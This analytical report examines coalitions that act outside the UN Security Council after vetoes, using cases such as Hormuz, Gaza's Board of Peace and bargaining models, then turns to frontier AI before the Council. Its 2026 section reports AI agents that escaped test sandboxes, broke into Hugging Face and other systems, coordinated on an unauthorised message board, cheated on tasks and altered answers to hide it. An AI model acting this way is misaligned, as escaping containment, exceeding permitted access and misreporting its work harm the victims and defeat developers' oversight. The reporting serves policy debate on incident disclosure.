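A naval coalition did follow a veto in 2026, although the veto was probably not the cause. After the United States attacked Iran in February, Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain and other Gulf states first wanted the Council to authorise force to reopen the strait, but China, France and Russia objected. The sponsors weakened the text until it only "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate defensive measures such as escorts. China and Russia still vetoed it on 7 April, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia and China Veto UN Security Council Resolution on Hormuz Security* (2026). Ten days later France and Britain convened 51 countries, according to the UK government's *Joint Statement by President Macron and Prime Minister Starmer* (2026). Twenty-eight governments backed a defensive mission on 12 May in the UK government's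 *Joint statement on the Multinational Military Mission for the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). They did not need the vetoed text, which would have given them no new powers. But like the force for Ukraine, the mission must wait for the fighting to end. Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* reports that it had not begun by late October, while the US Navy was escorting ships on its own.

### The Board of Peace

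The United States vetoed six draft resolutions on the Gaza war between October 2023 and September 2025. Outside the Council, it then negotiated a ceasefire that took effect in October 2025. Under Trump's 20-point plan, a new Board of Peace chaired by Trump would oversee Gaza.

The Council endorsed the plan on 17 November 2025 in Resolution 2803, by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It welcomed the Board as a transitional administration that would coordinate reconstruction until the Palestinian Authority had reformed. It also authorised an International Stabilization Force to help demilitarise the territory, and asked for a report every six months. Russia had drafted a rival text but let the American one pass, largely because Arab governments and the Palestinian Authority supported it.

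The Board's charter, which Trump and the first members signed in Davos on 22 January 2026, is much broader. It does not mention Gaza and allows the Board to promote peace in any area "affected or threatened by conflict". Members serve three-year terms, but a country that pays more than $1 billion in cash in the first year can stay indefinitely. The charter names Trump personally as chairman. He decides whom to invite, and majority decisions need his approval. He can also choose his successor, and the charter does not require him to step down when his presidency ends.

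More than 20 countries had joined by the Board's first meeting in February 2026, including Argentina, Egypt, Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE. The United States was the only permanent member of the Council to have joined. Trump said that the United States would contribute $10 billion and that nine other members had pledged $7 billion for Gaza.

India attended that meeting only as an observer. In January it had complained about platforms that run parallel to the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres had defended the Council's unique authority against "ad-hoc" coalitions. France objected that the charter went beyond Gaza and called the UN's role into question. António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' meetings, said the EU had serious doubts about the Board's scope, governance and compatibility with the UN Charter. British ministers were uneasy that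 Trump had invited Putin.

The Board's defenders argue that the UN had failed to stop the war, and that only the United States had enough influence over both Israel and the Arab governments to stop it. The argument about American influence is strong, but the one about the UN's failure is weaker, because American vetoes were a major reason for that failure. Defenders can also point out that the Council itself gave the Board its role in Gaza. But Resolution 2803 gives the Board no authority outside Gaza, where it has only the authority that its members and the host government grant it.

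The Board's record in Gaza is mixed. Its envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Council on 30 November 2026 that all the hostages had come home, major military operations had shrunk and more aid was arriving (Arab News, *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*). On 30 July Palestinian factions, including Hamas, agreed to give up their weapons under independent checks and hand over the government of Gaza, but they have yet to do either. Israeli strikes continue daily, and more than a million people face the winter in tents (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

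Many of the remaining steps depend on Israel. In its second report to the Council, in November, the Board complained that Israel had not let the Board's committee of Palestinian administrators start work or taken the decisions needed for a new police force, according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026). Israel approved the stabilisation force only on 29 November, more than a year after the Council authorised it. The first several hundred soldiers, from Morocco, are due to go to the ruins of Rafah, in southern Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) notes that Israel's approval did not cover the police or the administrators, without whom the Board cannot carry out its plan to disarm Hamas.

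### With and without a permanent member

The Board has advantages that Ukraine's supporters could not obtain. The United States, which founded it, drafted the Council resolution that gave it a mandate and would have vetoed any resolution against it. The Board can also press Israel through the United States, which supplies much of Israel's weaponry. No member of the special tribunal or the price-cap coalition has comparable influence over Russia.

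Yet that influence depends on how far the American president chooses to use it. The Board can criticise Israel in a report, but pressure beyond that is largely Trump's decision, and no majority of members can overrule him. The bodies for Ukraine are slower and poorer, but they depend less on one government. When American policy changed in 2025, Britain and Germany took over the arms-supply group and the EU lowered its price cap without Washington, whereas the Board would be unlikely to survive a similar change by its founder.

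A government that distrusts the claims commission can ignore it with little consequence, because the commission has no power over anyone's territory. People in Gaza, however, cannot opt out of the Board of Peace and have no vote in it.

The Council's authorisation for the Board and the stabilisation force in Gaza expires on 31 December 2027. Until then, the United States can veto any attempt to withdraw the authorisation. The United States will need nine votes in the Council and no veto from China or Russia to extend it.

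## When such bodies form, and when they work

A government facing a veto can back down or turn to willing partners. Its choice depends largely on its outside option, meaning what it could achieve without the Council. The outside option also affects bargaining inside the Council, because a permanent member can block a resolution but often cannot stop other states from acting afterwards.

### How an outside option changes a bargain

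*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses a mathematical model of a superpower bargaining with states that want different things and hold vetoes. In the model, if the superpower can act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, it can win agreements that the others would otherwise veto. These agreements usually fall short of what it wants most.

As an invented example, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures the strength of the response to a crisis. Nobody has responded yet, so the status quo is 0. The veto-holder wants a weak response of 2, and a coalition wants 8. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and what it wants, and each side accepts any proposal that leaves it no worse off than having no deal.

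If the coalition cannot act alone, the response stays at 0 unless the two sides reach a deal. Without a deal, the veto-holder loses 2 and the coalition loses 8. The veto-holder therefore accepts any response from 0 to 4. The coalition would also accept anything in that range, but it cannot get more than 4.

Now suppose the coalition can achieve a response of 8 alone, losing 2 in money, lives or goodwill. It would lose no more than that without a deal, so it refuses anything below 6. The veto-holder would lose 6 if the coalition went ahead, so it accepts anything up to 8. Both sides therefore accept any result from 6 to 8. The veto-holder agrees to much more than it wants because its veto no longer keeps the response at 0.

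A weak outside option has a different effect. Suppose acting alone costs the same 2 but reaches only 3. The coalition would lose 7 (5 for the distance and 2 for the cost), slightly less than the 8 it would lose by doing nothing, so it would still act. The veto-holder would lose only 1 if the coalition acted alone, so it would accept only outcomes from 1 to 3.

| What the coalition can do alone | Coalition's loss without a deal | Veto-holder's loss without a deal | Results both accept |
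|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Reach 8 at a cost of 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Reach 3 at a cost of 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 to 3 |

So the coalition's best possible deal is lower with a weak outside option (3) than with none (4). The veto-holder can refuse a result of 4 because it would be content to let the coalition try alone.

The veto-holder must also believe that the coalition will act. Voeten found that doubt about this can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid. In the example, a veto-holder that thinks a strong coalition is bluffing offers no more than 4. The coalition refuses and acts, so it loses 2 and the veto-holder loses 6. If they had agreed on 7, the coalition would have lost only 1 and the veto-holder only 5.

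The founding of the IAEA fits this logic well, since the Soviet Union softened its position once the United States and its partners could go ahead alone. Iraq in 2003 is a poor fit. The United States could clearly invade without the Council, so by this logic France and Russia should have accepted a resolution close to the American position, but they refused. The most likely explanation is that the two sides were also fighting over the Council's approval. The United States and Britain wanted it, and the opponents did not want to give it to a war they thought unjustified. A scale that measures only the response to a crisis does not account for who endorsed that response.

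In *Can the UN Security Council Still Help Keep the Peace?*, Hathaway and Patrick (2024) report an argument from an expert workshop that obstructive members might compromise if they were reminded that states have alternatives to the Council. This might apply especially to Russia, which has fewer other sources of influence than China or the United States. Russia has since cast at least three vetoes in 2026 alone. It had little reason to hold back on Western Sahara, because the United States had no replacement for the UN mission ready outside the Council.

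### When the threat to go elsewhere fails

Voeten's model explains why a permanent member might give way. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) focuses on what happens when it doesn't. The term describes cases in which a coalition dissatisfied with one international institution challenges it by using another with conflicting rules or practices. The coalition may move to an existing institution, as Britain did when it took the question of blame for chemical attacks in Syria to the OPCW, or found a new one, as eleven governments did to monitor sanctions on North Korea.

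In their account, the process begins when a coalition fails to change an institution from within. If the coalition has no outside option, the institution carries on as before. If it has one, the institution should normally adapt, because it would otherwise lose authority. But it may fail to adapt, either because its members do not believe the coalition will use that option or because someone with the power to block change does so. A rival body becomes likely only after this failure.

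A new body is therefore partly a sign that bargaining has failed. Morse and Keohane apply the term "contested multilateralism" only to conflicts between separate institutions, so it does not cover the General Assembly's efforts to get around the Council, such as Uniting for Peace or the Syrian evidence archive.

In one case, the Council itself gave way under pressure from a court. After the September 2001 attacks, the Council greatly expanded a list of people linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, whose assets every UN member had to freeze. Nobody on the list could appeal to an independent body, and a name came off only if every member of the Council's sanctions committee agreed. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, sued in the European Union's courts in December 2001. In January 2008, an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that the EU regulation carrying out the sanctions violated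 his rights.

The Council did not change its procedure in response. Morse and Keohane infer that its members thought an adverse judgment too unlikely to act on. The court struck down the regulation later that year, which put the sanctions at risk in all 27 EU countries. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. In 2011 it strengthened the office so that when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the committee must agree unanimously to keep it. By 2013 this process had removed 26 people from the list, and only three requests had failed.

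The EU court succeeded because the Council needed European governments to freeze the money, and France and Britain could not veto a judgment. The court also demanded a change that the permanent members could accept, and they probably would not have given up much more to save one sanctions list.

The response to a rival body may also depend on how much of the existing institution it challenges. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, distinguish coalitions that object to an institution's policies from those that object to its political order. The governments monitoring North Korea object to policy, since they still want the Council to restore its own panel. The Board of Peace comes closer to challenging the political order, because its charter reaches well beyond Gaza.

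Governments that want less international involvement can also turn to options outside the UN. Mali, with Russian backing, made the Council withdraw UN peacekeepers in 2023 and relied on Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group instead (Gowan, 2025, *The UN Between Decline and Renewal*).

### The smallest group that gains by acting

The value of an outside option depends on the partners who back it. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973), the economist Thomas Schelling offered a way to think about how many are enough. He considered situations in which each participant does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. He called the smallest number of participants who gain by cooperating, even if nobody else joins them, k. Outsiders gain more because they share the benefit without contributing,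 but the members of a group of k or more can accept this because they still gain.

The size of k depends on the problem. Schelling's easy example is a lighthouse. If it costs 100 and is worth 12 to each shipowner, nine owners can share the cost and still gain, however many others use the light for free. Whaling is harder because the outcome depends on how many whalers stay out of the agreement. If enough outsiders hunt without limit, the whales disappear, and no group gains anything by limiting its own catch.

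Eleven governments can pay for the reports on North Korea, and a bank in a twelfth country can read them without making them less useful to anyone else. Export controls are harder for a small group to maintain, because one outside supplier can undo the work of all the members. COCOM could restrict exports of advanced computers for years because few countries outside it made them. Nuclear disarmament in 1946 was harder still. A smaller coalition could not have replaced the Baruch Plan, because the United States would have gained nothing by giving up its bombs in a group that left out the Soviet Union.

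Schelling also asked how the temptation to stay outside a group changes as the group grows. Joining a group that funds a lighthouse gets cheaper as more owners share the cost. But each whaler that holds back leaves more whales for the others, so the temptation to stay outside grows. The price cap on Russian oil has the same weakness, because each buyer that joins leaves more discounted oil for China and India.

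He assumed for simplicity that all participants were alike, though states are not. But he noted that someone who affects others twice as much, and is affected twice as much, counts as two. By that measure, the United States was equivalent to many members in COCOM, while a long list of small members may add up to very little, as the almost 50 countries listed in the Iraq coalition did.

In *Foreign Policy* in 2009, Naim recommended a similar idea, which he called "minilateralism". He advised bringing together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest impact on a problem, a number that would vary with the problem. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on an international law blog, objected that Naim and most of those who answered him had almost entirely ignored legality and norms. This omission is serious because a small group chosen for its power has no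 obvious right to speak for everyone else.

### Six conditions, twelve cases

These theories and the history since 1946 suggest six conditions that might help:

- a threat that the members share and outsiders can see
- a leader that pays a large part of the cost
- leverage, meaning force or goods that the target cannot easily resist or replace
- a legal basis that does not depend on the Council
- a task that the members can carry out without the target's cooperation
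- staff and machinery that already exist

The table applies them to twelve bodies and actions. The entries are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several one step higher or lower.

| Case | Shared threat | Leader that pays | Leverage | Legal basis | Task without the target | Existing machinery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1949 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No Soviet attack on a member |
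| COCOM, 1949 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably slowed Soviet computing; goods leaked |
| Suez force, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Invaders left |
| Hungary committee, 1957 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong report; Soviet troops stayed |
| Kosovo bombing, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yugoslav forces left, after mass expulsions |
| Iraq invasion, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Government fell; no weapons programme found |
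| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some cargoes stopped |
| Syrian evidence archive, 2016 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Helped convict suspects in five countries |
| Russian oil price cap, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reduced Russia's income |
| North Korea monitoring team, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Detailed reports; violations continue |
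| Tribunal for aggression, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Has heard no cases |
| Force for Ukraine, 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not deployed |

### What helps a body form

Ten of the twelve bodies faced a clear, shared threat. Morse and Keohane suggest that challenges to existing institutions should be common after major crises, and several of these bodies formed soon after one. The five Brussels powers signed their treaty within weeks of the communist takeover in Prague. But Iraq shows that a powerful leader can assemble a coalition around a threat that many governments doubt.

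In all six cases where a leader clearly paid, that leader was the United States. According to Martin's article *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, most sanctions efforts also begin with one state, and others are tempted to let it bear the costs. The leader wins them over with threats, such as the American threats to cut off aid in COCOM, or with favours on other issues. Martin's book *Coercive cooperation* tests this account against 99 sanctions cases since 1945 and concludes that an international institution and a leader willing to accept heavy costs make the effort more credible.

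States can set up such an arrangement without a superpower's support. In the 1990s European governments and campaign groups failed to add strict limits on landmines to an existing weapons convention, so they negotiated a separate ban. Governments signed it in December 1997 and it took effect less than two years later, although China, Russia and the United States all opposed it. Russia's absence later weakened the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never accepted the same limits.

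Building on an existing organisation mostly saves time. Schelling pointed out that a coalition formed for some other purpose already has members, and a way to make decisions and hold members to them. At Suez, the UN could put the commander of its existing truce observers in charge of the new force. The Board of Peace had no such organisation to build on, but Israel's slow approval delayed the Board's soldiers more than this did.

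A legal basis also helps, though states with enough military power can act without one, as they did in Kosovo and Iraq. It mainly helps by attracting support from governments that have no stake in the leader's success. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states work through international organisations partly to send information. If an institution whose members hold widely different views supports a policy, foreign governments and their publics learn something about the leader's intentions and the policy's likely consequences.

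By this argument, a vote by America's closest allies carries little information, because they might support the United States anyway. The North Korea monitoring team has this weakness. The 64 votes for a ceasefire at Suez were much more informative.

### What makes it effective

Having many members does not make a body effective. Drezner (2000) reviews statistical tests of economic sanctions and reports that none found a significant positive link between the sanctions' success and cooperation among the states imposing them. Some found a negative link, and at least four studies concluded that the successful cases had the least cooperation.

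These results do not prove that partners do harm. A government that can get its way alone has little reason to recruit partners, so large coalitions probably face the most stubborn targets. But partners can also slow decisions and demand exemptions, as Greece did for ships carrying Russian gas. Either way, the number of founding members is poor evidence that a body will work.

Two conditions in the table best distinguish the cases that achieved their aims from those that did not. The more successful bodies had leverage over the target or a task that did not require such leverage. NATO had both. The Suez operation could not succeed until Britain and France withdrew, but the United States had the means to press them to do so.

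The committee on Hungary could not achieve its main aim, a Soviet withdrawal, without Soviet cooperation. Its smaller task, interviewing refugees, required no Soviet help, and the committee did it well. The founders of the Syrian archive deliberately chose a task of this kind.

The tribunal for aggression and the force for Ukraine respond to a real threat, and both have organised members and at least an arguable legal basis. But the tribunal cannot try Putin while he holds office, and the force cannot deploy until Russia stops fighting. More members would give the tribunal more authority and make the force stronger, but they would not remove either obstacle.

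Tasks that do not need the target's cooperation usually consist of recording, withholding or preparing, and they seldom stop harm while it is happening. Gowan finds a similar limit in the growing use of the International Court of Justice, whose recent cases have not had a major impact on the wars they concern.

Leverage weakens as the target finds other suppliers or, as Russia did, buys its own tankers. It may also work too slowly to prevent the harm, as in Kosovo. And a government may decline to use its leverage, which is the Board of Peace's difficulty with Israel.

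Funding matters more after a body is founded than before. Participants in the workshop that Hathaway and Patrick describe observed that arrangements outside the UN often suffer from underinvestment. The Syrian archive has the same problem, even though it is part of the UN.

Iraq shows that a coalition can meet the conditions for effectiveness and still be wrong about the facts. The coalition had a leader, overwhelming force and a task it could complete without Iraqi consent, and it brought down the government within weeks, but it had misjudged the threat. A coalition that can act alone is also under less pressure to let others check its facts.

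### Limits of the evidence

Twelve cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions matters, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. The United States supplied both leadership and leverage in most of the strongest cases, so their effects are hard to separate. Each outcome also had other causes. The run on sterling was only one of Britain's reasons to leave Egypt, and no one can know whether the Soviet Union would have attacked Western Europe without NATO.

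Leverage is also hard to judge in hindsight. American control over dollars looks decisive at Suez partly because Britain gave way. If Macmillan had found a loan elsewhere, the same control would look weak. Historians already know the outcome, so a fair test would need ratings of leverage made beforehand, perhaps by intelligence services.

The theories have had little testing of this kind. Morse and Keohane say that they offer a concept and some hypotheses, which they have not tested systematically. A 2023 article on ad hoc coalitions, listed under Karlsrud and Rieker, defines them by their single task, short notice and limited life, and likewise acknowledges that nobody yet knows how they affect international organisations or crisis response.

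The largest gap in the evidence concerns bodies that never formed. A foreign ministry that sounds out ten partners and gives up after three refusals may leave only a few telegrams as a record. Successful threats to form a rival body are also hard to detect, because once a permanent member gives way, there is no longer a reason to form one. Histories of the bodies that did form therefore omit the weakest alternatives to the Council and some of the strongest.

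A better study would start from the 265 proposals that vetoes had blocked by April 2026 and examine what states did after each one. It would still miss COCOM and the Kosovo war, because no government put a proposal for either to a vote.

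## 2023 to 2026: Frontier AI reaches the Security Council

The Security Council has discussed AI repeatedly since July 2023, but here too no government has put a draft resolution on frontier AI to a vote. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The discussion changed most in 2026, after AI systems being tested at American companies broke into other organisations' computers.

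### From general warnings to an open split

Britain called the Council's first meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023, during its month as president. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (which sets standards for air travel) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (which reviews research). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said governments could not leave AI development to companies alone and needed reliable ways to test what AI systems could do.

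China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that the subject belonged in the Council and wanted experts to discuss it in specialised forums first, for several years if necessary.

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired the next formal meeting on 19 December 2024. Ministers from several countries attended (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024). The Biden administration had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote in March 2024. The resolution set out non-binding principles for safe and trustworthy systems.

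Members also held "Arria-formula" meetings, informal gatherings that any member can organise. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one in December 2023, where Albania and the United Arab Emirates raised hate speech and disinformation, and another in April 2025, organised by France, Greece and South Korea.

Donald Trump was president by the next high-level debate, on 24 September 2025. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Both governments had offered general warnings two years earlier, but they now disagreed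 about whether international institutions should have any authority over AI.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired that debate, and speakers raised very different concerns. According to the UN's summary, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, warned of biological weapons, cyberattacks and a loss of human control. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, praised AI's potential for early warning of conflict but feared that it could cause accidental escalation. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted humans to oversee military systems, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* concludes that the Council would need a narrower focus if it took the subject further.

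Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to rise to the challenge of governing AI, as he said it had with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. But a Soviet veto stopped the Council from approving the first plan for nuclear control, and the General Assembly, rather than the Council, created the first armed peacekeeping force.

On 31 December 2025, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international security. In *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Pytlak argues that because such technologies clearly affect the Council's work, the question is now how it can respond to them. But a joint statement commits only the governments that sign it, and these four were five short of the votes needed for a resolution.

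### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents could hack in environments that were supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said it was the first company to publicly disclose an attack by autonomous agents. The Indian Express reports that its staff used AI to fight the intrusion and chose a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

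The UN's new scientific panel on AI later described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own system, according to *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. In September, Bengio told the Council that agents in the summer's incidents had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and had altered their answers to hide it.

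The evidence for this incident is unusually good. The victim kept detailed records, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own. Bengio says that many independent experts have validated accounts of the agents' behaviour.

Less is public about an earlier case in Australia. On 23 September, in New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. The site held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. 444 adds that OpenAI told the Australian government months later, in a message to a general e-mail address, but gives no source for this. If this is right, the government depended on the developer to learn about the incident and could not respond while it was happening.

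| Incident | When | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, an online library of software for programmers | May 2026 | OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were involved |
| Australian Medicare statistics site | June 2026 | OpenAI reportedly told the government months later; Albanese told the public on 23 September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it; the UN's scientific panel described it in September |
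| Four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached outside systems during tests | Summer 2026 | Anthropic reported them |

No international body is known to have discovered any of these incidents. Investigators took years to attribute some chemical attacks in Syria, but the Hugging Face incident was attributed quickly because OpenAI came forward. If a developer stayed silent, investigators might have only the victim's records, which can show what an agent did without showing who was running it or why.

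### What four experts asked for

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on the 23rd, the day of Albanese's disclosure. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibilities because it was making expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

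Bengio spoke first (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

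He rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The argument has some merit, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. But Bengio did not expect companies to slow down voluntarily either, and a licensing requirement would apply to every developer in the country that imposed it.

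Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments two months earlier. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate incident reporting. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of threats.

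Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke by video and called AI the most important global security issue. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Amodei's view that misuse and loss of control were too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries. He suggested governments start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed a system for notifying governments of incidents that affect global security. His other requests, for common tests and ways to verify what states and companies promise, resembled Clark's in 2023.

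Delangue agreed that better disclosure was needed, and went further than the others by suggesting that companies should have to share the full records of what their agents had done. But he considered unequal access to powerful AI a greater danger than powerful AI itself, and recommended open-source models to widen access. Hugging Face's business depends on such models. His proposal is hard to reconcile with Bengio's licences, because a developer cannot easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

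All four wanted better incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic might gain from rules that also bind their competitors. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The companies' motives matter less for a reporting system than for other proposals, because its main effect would be to make them disclose embarrassing facts.

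### How the permanent members answered

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios repeated the rejection in the Council the next day, saying that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

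He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he cited work with developers on testing new models and clearing houses for fixing software vulnerabilities as evidence that the United States was acting at home. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. This is a reasonable objection to detailed global rules for a technology that changes every few months, but a weaker one to common tests and incident reports, which would help governments understand the technology.

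China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, in an apparent reference to the United States, and said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. China risked little by taking these positions that day, because the incidents that prompted the meeting involved American developers. Supporting international oversight would be harder for China if a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a foreign government's computers.

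According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide how. He accepted international dialogue if it took place between governments, included everyone and worked by consensus. Consensus would give Russia a veto in a new forum, like the one it has in the Council.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Barrot asked governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.

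| Permanent member | Before September 2026 | On 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Supported non-binding principles under Biden; rejected international control under Trump | Rejected global governance again; offered to share good practice |
| China | Gave a general warning in 2023; called for a consensus on governance in 2025 | Asked for regulation, emergency response and cooperation |
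| Russia | Doubted in 2023 that AI belonged in the Council | Wanted national controls, and dialogue by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Called the first meeting in 2023; spoke of both benefits and risks in 2025 | Wanted safer systems, more open companies and better preparation for accidents |
| France | Co-organised an informal meeting in April 2025 | Asked for common rules and a global mechanism |

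The American position changed the most. It shifted under a new administration, before any of the 2026 incidents, and the incidents did not reverse it. They seem to have influenced France and Britain more, which both spoke more about the companies' conduct than Lammy had a year earlier.

### A veto that nobody has cast

The meeting ended without an agreement. No state has brought a resolution on frontier AI to a vote, because potential sponsors expect a permanent member to veto it.

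The likelihood of a veto depends on the draft. The United States would almost certainly veto a draft creating a global AI regulator, and Russia might too. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be more likely to pass. The Council already requires all states to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and in September 2025 President Trump promised to lead an effort to use AI to help enforce the existing treaty against them.

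A duty to report incidents is the hardest case to predict. The United States agreed on a narrow arrangement with China for AI incidents in the same period as the Council meeting, so it apparently does not object to sharing such information with a rival. It may still object to a UN body collecting the information, or to a duty that the Council could later expand.

The expected American veto may not be the only reason there is no draft. Sponsors would have to agree on what counts as an incident and then find nine votes, and several elected members have been more concerned with military AI or unequal access to technology. Nobody outside the delegations can know whether a government has privately shown Washington a draft and given up.

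The United States also avoids some scrutiny if it never has to use its veto. A veto would normally lead to a General Assembly debate, but a draft that is never put to a vote does not. The Council can go on discussing AI, because its choice of agenda is procedural and can't be vetoed, but each of the high-level meetings described here was called by a country that happened to hold the presidency that month. The country that followed France as president had no duty to continue the discussion.

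The Council held a less formal discussion on 2 September 2026, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes. Such meetings can help diplomats learn about AI, but they cannot compel a developer to do anything.

### The Assembly's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly has gone somewhat further. On 26 August 2025 it adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

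The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish an annual report meant to inform governments without telling them what policy to adopt. Guterres had mentioned three models in 2023, and the Assembly chose something close to the climate panel, which has no inspectors and sets no standards. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

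China welcomed them as important platforms for building consensus (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The United States came to oppose the panel, which its diplomats called an overreach of the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. In the Security Council, the United States could have blocked the panel with its veto.

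In September, as the Assembly's new session opened, the panel published a short paper on the risks of AI agents, among its first outputs. The paper described the attack on Hugging Face, giving all UN members a common account of the incident about two months after it happened.

Bengio co-chairs the panel, and his speech to the Council went well beyond the panel's mandate. The panel may describe what licensing would involve but may not tell governments to adopt it. Some governments may find it harder to treat the panel as neutral when its co-chair campaigns for a particular policy. But saying nothing about the summer's events would probably not have made the panel more useful.

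Governments' interest in AI has grown. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

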